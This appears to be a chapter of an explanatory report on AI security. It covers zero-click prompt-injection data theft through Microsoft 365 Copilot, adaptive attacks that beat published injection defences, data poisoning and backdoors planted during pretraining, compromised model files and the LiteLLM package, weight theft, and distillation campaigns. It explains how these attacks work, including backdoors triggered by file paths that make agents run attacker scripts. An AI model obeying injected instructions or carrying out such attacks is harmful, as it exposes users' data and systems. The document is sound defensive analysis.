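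The image attack closely resembles EchoLeak, except that a different Microsoft service carries the data out. The other two attacks depend on features that let Copilot do more for its users. In Cato's tests of the saved-file attack, data reached the outside server one to eight minutes after the chat ended, although nobody had opened the file. The code ran in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that Microsoft's documentation described as blocking outgoing traffic, according to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026). Microsoft rated the flaw behind the saved-file attack critical.

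Cato's researchers say that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Their company sells protection for AI systems and benefits when people are alarmed, but findings from 2026 support their claim. In June, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a one-click theft of emails and login codes through Copilot. Lahav's document attack followed in August, along with another set of flaws, CoSnitch, which TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported.

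Other developers have had the same problem. An attack using ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, also began with hidden instructions in an email. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the monitoring software on their computer might not have recorded it.

Cato knows of no customers harmed through ReLeak. As with EchoLeak, the evidence comes from researchers testing a product. It proves that the thefts were possible but gives little indication of how often criminals attempt them. The absence of known victims is only modestly reassuring, because a customer would have difficulty noticing a leak that runs entirely through the provider's servers.

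### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Willison describes EchoLeak as an instance of the "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to text an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. The accounting firm's assistant has all three, because it reads client records, reads incoming letters and sends email.

Removing any one of them stops the theft. An assistant that never sees outside text receives no instructions from a thief. One that reads strangers' letters but has no access to private records has nothing secret to reveal. An assistant with access to both but no way to send anything out might be tricked into copying the payroll file into an answer, but that answer would go to the employee who asked, not to the thief. This is still a problem if the employee should not see the file.

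Each ability is useful, so customers and product teams add them one at a time, often without noticing when a system has all three. The ability to send data out is the hardest to recognise. Data can leave through anything that makes a computer contact an address the model's output can influence, including a picture in an answer, a link in a saved file and a preview that a server generates in the background. Copilot could not send email on its own when researchers found EchoLeak, so a designer might have wrongly concluded that it had no way to send data out.

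Willison's rule covers only data theft. An attacker who wants the assistant to change the bank details on an invoice or delete a folder does not need data to leave the firm. The attack needs only an assistant that reads outside text and has permission to make the change. A later section covers controls, including designs that remove or limit one of these abilities.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

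Before 2025, many published defences appeared to stop nearly all injections and jailbreaks. Their inventors had usually tested them on fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 defences against attackers who could adapt.

Three of the researchers' four attack methods were automated. In each, a program proposed an attacking text, scored the system's response, and used the score to produce a better text. One method used a language model to rewrite the most successful texts, another had the attacking model learn from its scores, and the third used calculations on the target model's internal values. The fourth method was a public competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the method that seemed most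 promising, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

| Kind of defence | How it is meant to work | How often adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks the trusted text, repeats the user's request or adds a protective instruction | Over 95% against all three defences |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% against all three |
| Filtering | Uses a separate detector to block suspicious text | Over 90% against three detectors, 71% against the fourth |
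| Secret checks | Runs a hidden test that an injected instruction should disturb | 76% to 95% against one defence; attackers also bypassed the other in every case |

Two of the prompting defences had let through as few as 1 per cent of the standard attacks on the same benchmark. One of the training defences had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent, which the adaptive attack raised to 96 per cent. For the first secret check, the higher figure is for an attacker who knew how the defence worked, and the lower figure is for one who did not.

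Many of the winning texts did not look like attacks. Some imitated the system's own instructions, while others presented the harmful action as a formality, such as a company policy that anyone who reschedules a meeting must also delete a certain file. A detector strict enough to catch such sentences would also block much normal office correspondence.

The study was designed to test whether the defences could be beaten, and it gave the attackers advantages that many real ones would lack. They had ample computing power, and when they attacked the filters they could see the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The competition partly addresses this limitation, since its participants often had only limited feedback and still beat every defence they faced. As a group, they succeeded on every task in a selected set, compared with 69 per cent for the automated search. However, a task counted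 as beaten if any one of them managed it, so the result reflects the ability of a crowd more than that of a typical hacker.

The defences also used different benchmarks, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. The percentages also don't predict how a model released in late 2026 would perform. The study shows that a near-zero score on a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence of safety, because the same defences failed against attacks designed to beat them.

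### Success rates in 2026

Developers have begun to publish how often prompt injection attacks succeed in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that has since been superseded, gave separate figures for different kinds of work. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attacks on the model in a restricted coding environment failed.

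When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them, a reduction of about a quarter.

If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, an attacker would reach 78.6 per cent after about eight tries and near certainty long before the 200th. The slower observed rise suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some situations and almost always fail in others. An average success rate does not show defenders which situations are the vulnerable ones.

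In June, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog citing the same card, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time against Mythos 5 and 2.09 per cent of the time against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

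In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, CAISS researchers drew a different conclusion from that card. They found the model and its safeguards less effective at blocking injections, and complained that Anthropic had reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both accounts can be right, because a model can lead on one benchmark and fall behind an older model on another. Anthropic's summary, for example, put Mythos 5 between two of its predecessors on coding and computer-use safety tests.

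Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, called it the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection. The direction on such benchmarks is encouraging, but the figures from different cards do not form a single trend. Opus 4.6 scored zero on coding in February and the later Opus 4.8 scored 2.09 per cent, probably more because the test was harder than because the model was weaker. A firm choosing an assistant should look for the rate on the kind of work it plans to do, reported with the number of attempts and how freely the attackers could adapt.

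### Can better models solve the problem?

David C doubts that prompt injection can be solved completely, because language models lack the separation between commands and data that protects databases. Every defence inside the model is a learned tendency. Lists of forbidden phrases work even less well, because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways.

He also worries that companies are connecting language models to their systems in much the same way that website builders adopted SQL, widely and before most of them had dealt with injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. There may be no equivalent fix for language models.

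The reply is that security rarely requires perfection, and that training and filters have made attacks harder. If the success rate of adaptive attacks on coding tasks has really fallen from about 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent, an attacker needs roughly five times as many attempts for each success. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested, but they accept that filters stop careless attackers. Their paper also finds some hope in older work on images. Training on a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection there, but models became meaningfully more robust when developers generated fresh attacks against the model throughout its training. The protection covered only the types of attack used in training. Those were small changes to images, and people can change a letter in many more ways.

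Much of this dispute arises because the two sides are addressing different questions. A benchmark rate describes how a model performs against a particular set of attackers, while David C asks whether anything guarantees the same result against the next attacker. Lower rates are real progress, but no number of failed attacks can provide that guarantee. A designer therefore has good reason to buy the more resistant model, but not to rely on it alone.

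### What a low rate means against a persistent attacker

Suppose each attempt has a 0.41 per cent chance of succeeding. An attacker who makes 200 independent attempts then has about a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with almost 99 per cent if the chance per attempt were 2.09 per cent. The improvement is worth having, particularly against someone who gives up early, but a determined attacker is still more likely than not to succeed.

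An attacker can also try many victims once each. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Microsoft 365 Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral. At the same success rate, one email to each of 10,000 firms would succeed at 41 of them on average. The actual number might be far from 41 because the firms all use the same product, so the same wording may fail at nearly all of them or work at nearly all of them until the provider fixes the flaw.

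David C expects that most attackers will have to refine their text, and recommends logging failed tool requests so that defenders can spot these attempts early. This works when the attacker tests the text on the victim's system, but an attacker who buys a subscription to the same assistant can test it privately, and the victim's log may then contain only the attempt that worked.

The accounting firm therefore has to assume that some letter will eventually get through, and ask what the assistant could do then. If the assistant can email any client file to any address, a success rate of 0.41 per cent may be too high. If it can only draft replies that an employee reads before sending, the firm might accept a much higher rate. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

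## Attacks through training data, model files and suppliers

A hostile letter reaches the accounting firm's assistant while it is in use. An attacker can also act much earlier, by tampering with the data used to train the model or the software needed to run it, so the assistant may be compromised before the firm receives any letter.

### How training can hide a behaviour

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the model behaves. The change may show all the time, as when a model favours one car maker over another. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase, is present.

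A model learns a backdoor the same way it learns everything else, through small adjustments to its weights that improve its predictions. If a few hundred training documents contain an odd phrase followed by nonsense, those adjustments link the phrase to nonsense. Ordinary documents never contain the phrase, so training on them does little to undo the link.

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because a tester who does not know the trigger has to find it by chance. A five-word trigger from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of 10^20 combinations. The model's scores look normal until someone enters the trigger.

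Data for pretraining, the long first stage of training, comes mostly from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting text into the training data. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, selected set of examples to turn the model into an assistant. This set is harder for outsiders to reach, but contractors often supply part of it, and Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors.

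An attacker can also plant text in the documents an agent retrieves, which is a form of prompt injection, or in the notes that some agents keep between sessions. Chu cites an attack that used only ordinary queries to insert false entries into agents' memories and succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time. Such an entry can affect an unrelated task weeks later, and the log of that task will not show where the entry came from. The firm can delete the entry because the model's weights are unchanged, whereas a developer with a poisoned model may have to retrain it.

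### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on poisoning during pretraining. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (another name for weights). Half of them, including all the models with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, received 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received half or double that ratio. The largest models processed 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data.

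Each poisoned document contained normal text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. Anthropic explains that the researchers chose this harmless effect partly because they could measure it without further training.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant visibly worse text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in all the models trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

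Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. At this study's average document length, that share would be about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest, so poisoning would become harder as models grew. If 250 documents are enough for both, larger models are easier to poison, because their training data comes from more sources where an attacker can plant text.

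The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

These results do not show that 250 web pages could plant a dangerous behaviour in a leading model. Gibberish is easy to teach, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with frontier models. The study did not test whether the pretraining backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes the same point about a backdoor that steals data. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training set, since anyone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that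 page longer.

### How much planted text gets through

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment left on a web page would end up in training data. The researchers used stored copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, and posted nothing on live sites. Comments appeared on 3.4 per cent of the pages. When the researchers replaced these comments with planted text, the software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these rates give a chance of about 0.13 per cent per page that planted text would reach the training data.

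An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages don't allow comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,000 comments, which is easy to automate. But the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, compared with about 1,680 tokens for a document in the 250-document study, so 250 comments might not have the same effect. Developers' own filters may also be stricter than the public ones Graf and colleagues tested.

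The researchers then trained small models on planted claims that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When these claims made up 0.1 per cent of the training text, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the gap shrank from 19 points to less than 3. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

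### A backdoor that runs commands

In a later and more worrying experiment, a backdoor survived fine-tuning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then fine-tuned them on only clean data to make agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website.

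The largest agent, with 0.1 per cent of its pretraining text poisoned, had 32 tries at each test request. It produced the command at least once for 92.7 per cent of requests when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and for 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a rare string of characters. The rates for a single try are lower.

An attacker has to place a rare string where the agent will read it, but users supply the string themselves if it is part of a file path. A backdoor triggered by the folder name of a popular tax program could in principle activate almost exclusively at accounting firms. Standard tests did not reveal the backdoors. The poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for the clean model, and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

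This behaviour required far more poisoned data than gibberish did. In a single training run that used the rare string, 2,500 poisoned documents led the agent to produce the command for only 1.4 per cent of requests. The 0.1 per cent dose corresponds to roughly half a million documents of the same length. To plant that many through web comments, an attacker would have to try almost 400 million pages at Graf and colleagues' rate. An attacker with many websites, or with access to a data supplier, would have a better chance.

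The two studies also found opposite effects of model size, with Hu and colleagues' attack growing stronger in larger models. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning includes many ordinary questions, which can correct a general bias, but no examples of the trigger. Neither team tested a model close in size to today's leading models.

Poisoning can also expose secrets in the training data. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack on one person's Social Security number, which appeared in the training data. Adding 100 samples crafted to target the number made it possible to extract it from GPT-2 Small, a very small model from 2019, with no measurable change in the model's general abilities.

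### Catching poison, or containing it

Developers can keep provenance records of where each piece of training data came from, and use them to give less weight to pages where strangers can add text and to remove sources that turn out to be hostile. Graf and colleagues also suggest handling comments separately from a page's main text. But these records don't show whether the text is poisoned, and filters have little to detect when the poison reads like normal technical writing, as it did in Hu and colleagues' most successful design. Some developers have a model reword web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of the planted claims intact.

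After training, a developer can search the model for a backdoor. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that detect poisoned models or inputs. These methods require full access to the weights and a small set of clean data, so a customer who rents a model through a service can't use them. Even a developer who finds no backdoor can't be certain that the model has none.

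Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poison before the developer inspects the data and the model. The developer gets this advantage only if they do inspect them and know roughly what to look for. With prompt injection the order is reversed, so the attacker can adapt to the defence.

Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check what the agent does. Whatever triggers the backdoor, the agent must eventually issue a command, and software outside the model can block that command or ask a person to approve it. These checks would not catch a backdoor whose effect looks like normal work, such as a subtle flaw in a program the agent writes.

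### Model files, public hubs and changing tools

Organisations that run their own models usually download the weights from a public hub such as Hugging Face. If an attacker has tampered with the file, opening it can run the attacker's code. Developers long saved models in Python's pickle format, which can hold instructions for rebuilding the stored objects as well as the numbers. A program that opens the file normally carries out those instructions, including any the attacker has added. Safer formats such as safetensors hold only the numbers and a description of their layout, but they do not protect a user who also agrees to run a script supplied with the model.

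A model saved in a safe file format can still have a backdoor in its weights. Anyone can take an openly available model, fine-tune a backdoor into it and upload the result under a similar name. A digital signature lets users check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. It cannot show that the publisher used clean data, and it helps only users who know which publisher to expect.

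Agents add another kind of supplier, the providers of the outside tools they use. Many agents connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The supplier writes a description of the tool, which the agent's software passes to the model, so the supplier can hide instructions to the model in the description. Chu warns that an agent cannot tell a malicious MCP server from a legitimate one. A supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, can also make a harmless calendar tool malicious months after a firm approves it.

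The firm can store a digital fingerprint of the approved version and, if anything changes, block the tool until somebody reviews the change. This works for tool descriptions and for software on the firm's own machines. A tool on the supplier's server can start behaving differently while its description stays the same, so the firm also has to limit what data the tool receives.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

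LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets a program use more than 100 AI models through one interface. Programmers and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week, often on machines that hold keys to AI services and cloud accounts.

The attackers, a criminal group called TeamPCP, reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a tool that scans software for known flaws. They tampered with Trivy using an access token stolen through a badly configured workflow, an attack that came to light on 19 March, according to Akamai (2026). LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the newest version of Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), writing for the company in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that the scanner shared an environment with the rest of the build, including the long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The attackers obtained those credentials through the compromised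 scanner.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site for Python packages. The second ran its malicious code every time Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. The code collected passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and sent them to a website with a name like LiteLLM's. Where it could, it also spread to the victim's other servers and installed a backdoor.

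A bug in the attackers' malware helped to expose them. At FutureSearch, which uses LiteLLM in its product, a plug-in for the Cursor code editor had installed the package in the background. The bug made the malware start copies of itself until the computer crashed, and an engineer investigated with Claude Code's help. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes the company as the first to report the release to PyPI.

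PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 119,000 downloads of the LiteLLM package in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the compromised versions were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI runs the site and published a timeline, so its figure for the duration is probably more accurate. The download count doesn't measure the number of victims, since one automated system may download a package many times. In August the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations, but SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) notes that this figure is a reconstruction and still needs independent verification.

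Mercor, a supplier of training data that recruits experts to help train models for OpenAI and others, was the first company to confirm a breach. It said it was one of thousands of companies affected, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. SANS Internet Storm Center reported that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data, including source code, recorded interviews and passports.

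TeamPCP used credentials from each compromise to prepare the next, and tampered releases of another package, Telnyx, appeared three days later. Australian police arrested two alleged members in August (Krebs, 2026, *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*).

### The second compromise, and what controls can do

After March, LiteLLM's developers separated the stages of their build system, began signing their container images (packaged copies of the software) and worked on replacing long-lived publishing credentials. In October an unidentified attacker compromised the package again. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that the company had published by accident in May. Staff noticed and removed the file containing it but never cancelled the key. The attacker used the key to obtain a token that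 gave control of all the project's code.

This time the malicious version came out through LiteLLM's own release pipeline, as Wang (2026) acknowledges in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. The attacker used stolen tokens to both submit and approve it, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). It was downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models the logins gave access to.

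| Control | How it would have helped | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions: install only a named release whose fingerprint matches | Kept users of LiteLLM's official container image safe in March | Also keeps old flaws in place until someone updates |
| Waiting period: refuse releases less than, say, three days old | Longer than either malicious release was available | Delays urgent fixes, and relies on others to find the malware first |
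| Short-lived publishing credentials | Would have left no lasting password to steal in March | Little use once an attacker controls the release pipeline, as in October |
| Signatures and build records | Could have shown that the March files bypassed the normal release process | A hijacked pipeline can produce valid ones |
| Component list: an inventory of everything a product contains | Tells a company whether it has the package, even through a plug-in | Speeds up the response but prevents nothing |

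Schneier on Security's *Python Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026) calls component lists, build records and signing "really boring things" that the industry still has to do. Cancelling one exposed key in May, an even more routine task, would have closed the route the attacker used in the October failure.

The accounting firm probably installs none of these packages itself, but its assistant's provider may install hundreds. The firm can ask the provider for a component list and a promise to report compromises quickly. It can also limit the assistant's access so that a stolen key exposes as few client files as possible.

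## Stealing a model's weights or copying it through its interface

A stolen key lets an attacker use a model until someone cancels the key. An attacker who wants to keep the model must either copy its weights or reproduce its abilities from its answers, which anyone with an account can collect.

### Theft, extraction and distillation

Weight theft means copying the files that hold a model's weights. Extraction means working out a model's weights, or facts about its structure, from its answers. Distillation means training another model on those answers.

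| | Weight theft | Extraction | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A way to reach the files, and chips to run the model | An account, a great many queries and mathematical skill | A large supply of answers, a model to train, and the chips and engineers to train it |
| What the attacker ends up with | An exact copy | In published cases, a small part of the weights | A different model with some of the same abilities |
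| Does anyone break into a computer? | Usually, unless an insider copies the files | No | Not necessarily, though some distillers have used stolen keys |

Extraction is possible because every answer depends on the weights and so carries a little information about them. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary access to OpenAI's service to recover the embedding matrices of several models. These tables of numbers link tokens to a model's internal calculations and are a small part of its weights. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought extraction would be very easy, while others thought it obviously infeasible. It is also unclear how useful only some of the weights would be to a thief. A similar attack worked on mobile phones, where repeated queries revealed the secret key of an early algorithm for identifying phones to a network, although engineers had designed the algorithm to prevent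 this. The designers of current AI architectures did not try to prevent this kind of attack.

Distillation imitates a model's behavior without recovering any of its weights. Distillers send many prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, and save its answers. They then train their own model, the student, to give similar answers to the same prompts. The student can have a different size and architecture. It learns mainly the abilities the teacher showed in those answers, whereas a stolen copy has every ability of the original, including any that the developer keeps from customers.

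Many people use these words loosely. Lawfare, for example, gives "model extraction attacks" as another name for distillation attacks, and US officials often speak of "extracting" a model's capabilities when they mean distillation.

### RAND's 38 routes

RAND's 38 routes to the weights, or to a working equivalent, fall into nine categories.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a security company |
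| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | An intruder got into Uber in 2022 by sending deceptive messages to staff |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Intruders at DigiNotar, a company that vouched for websites' identities, issued false certificates that exposed many Iranians' Google accounts |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token that covered too much |
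| AI-specific routes | 5 | A flaw in graphics chips let one program read data that another had left in memory, which might include weights |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Researchers outside a room recovered decryption keys from a computer's electrical signals, using $3,000 of equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Criminals posing as night cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank |
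| Suppliers | 3 | Intruders reached the US retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | An attacker gets an accomplice hired by the developer |

Only five routes are specific to AI, and two of those are extraction and distillation. The other 33 would threaten any company with valuable files. Most are familiar to security specialists, and many depend on ordinary failures such as a guessable password, an unpatched program or a forgotten backup. A developer might guard the main copy of its weights well but overlook a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) on a researcher's server. But RAND scored eight routes as probably infeasible for anyone below OC4.

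Each route is usually one step in a longer operation. The attackers who breached LastPass, a password manager, exploited a flaw in software on an employee's personal computer, recorded the employee's password and used it to reach sensitive company material. The Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme used at least four zero-days. According to press reports that RAND cites, the attackers also compromised five suppliers and set up front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB device. Intruders can also combine hacking with distillation, for instance by using an employee's login to reset the usage limits on a customer account and collect answers faster.

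An attack with many steps gives the defender more chances to stop it. If an attack has three steps and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the attack has a 12.5 per cent chance of succeeding. But an attacker who fails at one step can often find another way past it, so a company that has dealt with deceptive emails still has to guard against attacks through its suppliers. A later section covers the measures that protect weight files.

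RAND's 2024 report cites two early leaks as precedents. A Meta language model appeared online in 2023, and in January 2024 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed the leak of a model whose performance reportedly approached GPT-4's.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

There is far more public evidence about distillation, although most of it comes from the companies and government that object to it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with its Claude models (Fortune, 2026). In April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based groups of similar campaigns against American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"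 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a more detailed accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and sent requests through several channels at once, including proxy services called "transfer stations" that hide where a request comes from.

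Some details are hard to reconcile. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But their list of distilled models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published.

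The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave figures for five companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then used it to train Qwen models |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Answered some of its own customers with Claude and saved exchanges for training |
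| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with some users of coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Used Claude to clean up captured reasoning for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |

Operators linked to Alibaba ran the largest campaign Anthropic had ever measured, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. In a June letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible, but it also found that some accounts in Alibaba's pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the companies used the same proxy networks. The count for each company may therefore be imprecise.

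A distiller may not need to contact the teacher's developer. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax allegedly set up a proxy service through a shell company to collect such records itself. If the accounting firm used an AI model through a cheap reseller, its clients' letters could end up in another company's training data.

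DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models.

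The ministry had answered an earlier accusation about Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot released in July. It argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). This is reasonable for training a model from scratch, but fine-tuning an existing model on a rival's answers takes much less time.

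Some evidence comes from outside governments and the companies involved. A paper by eight researchers from seven institutions, described by The Stack, suggests that Moonshot may have found a way to obtain hidden reasoning from leading US models. It also implicates Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Anthropic can count the requests that reach its servers, but it has to infer who sent them and how the answers were used, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Even so, its account, the agencies' advisory and the academic paper are together strong evidence that large-scale distillation took place. The agencies also claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work, but the evidence for this is weaker. They base the claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which do not show how much of a model's ability came from rival models' answers.

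### Reasoning traces and the October flaw

Many of these campaigns sought reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model produces before its final answer. Traces are especially useful for training because the student model can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes the company's defences. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) summarises an OpenAI experiment in which student models trained on exact traces for coding and defensive security outperformed those trained on summaries.

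Leading developers therefore often withhold the exact traces and show customers a summary. But a model may need its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so the service has to keep that reasoning available to the model while hiding it from the customer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign, first seen in July, in which the operators obtained protected reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the models, without breaking encryption or entering a database.

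In October, the security company Xint disclosed a flaw in OpenAI's application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software uses its models. The flaw was in compaction, a feature that condenses a long conversation so that a model can continue it. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Xint's researchers extracted raw reasoning traces from OpenAI's frontier models. According to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026), the flaw let the researchers move traces from one model to another, which could make it cheaper to distil a rival.

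Each model might protect its own reasoning well and still reveal reasoning that came from another model. Hernan and colleagues warned about this sort of gap between joined systems. Xint's work proves that the leak was possible, but it is not evidence that any rival developer used this flaw.

### Theft, breach of contract or competition?

A company that distils a model through a paid account is using a service open to anyone who pays. China's commerce ministry objects to calling this an "attack", according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

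People who call distillation theft point to how the distillers got the answers. Anthropic alleges that proxy operators used false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen API keys, and the Kratsios memo accused distillers of jailbreaking models to expose proprietary information. The case is stronger when distillers extract hidden reasoning, which the developer has chosen not to sell. Copying a model can be theft even though the developer still has it, because the owner of a stolen trade secret also keeps the original. Anthropic also objects on safety grounds, because its safeguards do not carry over to the student model. In its own research, distillation helped a student gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects.

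The theft argument is weaker for ordinary answers, because the developer sold them to the customer. AI developers are also in an awkward position when they call training on someone else's text theft, since they train their own models on text from the public web.

For those answers, breach of contract is a better description. A customer breaches the contract by training a rival model on the answers after agreeing not to. In February, Anthropic itself complained that the three companies had violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If SenseTime bought its transcripts from a vendor, it may never have promised Anthropic anything about them. A developer would also struggle to sue a proxy operator who signed up under a false name.

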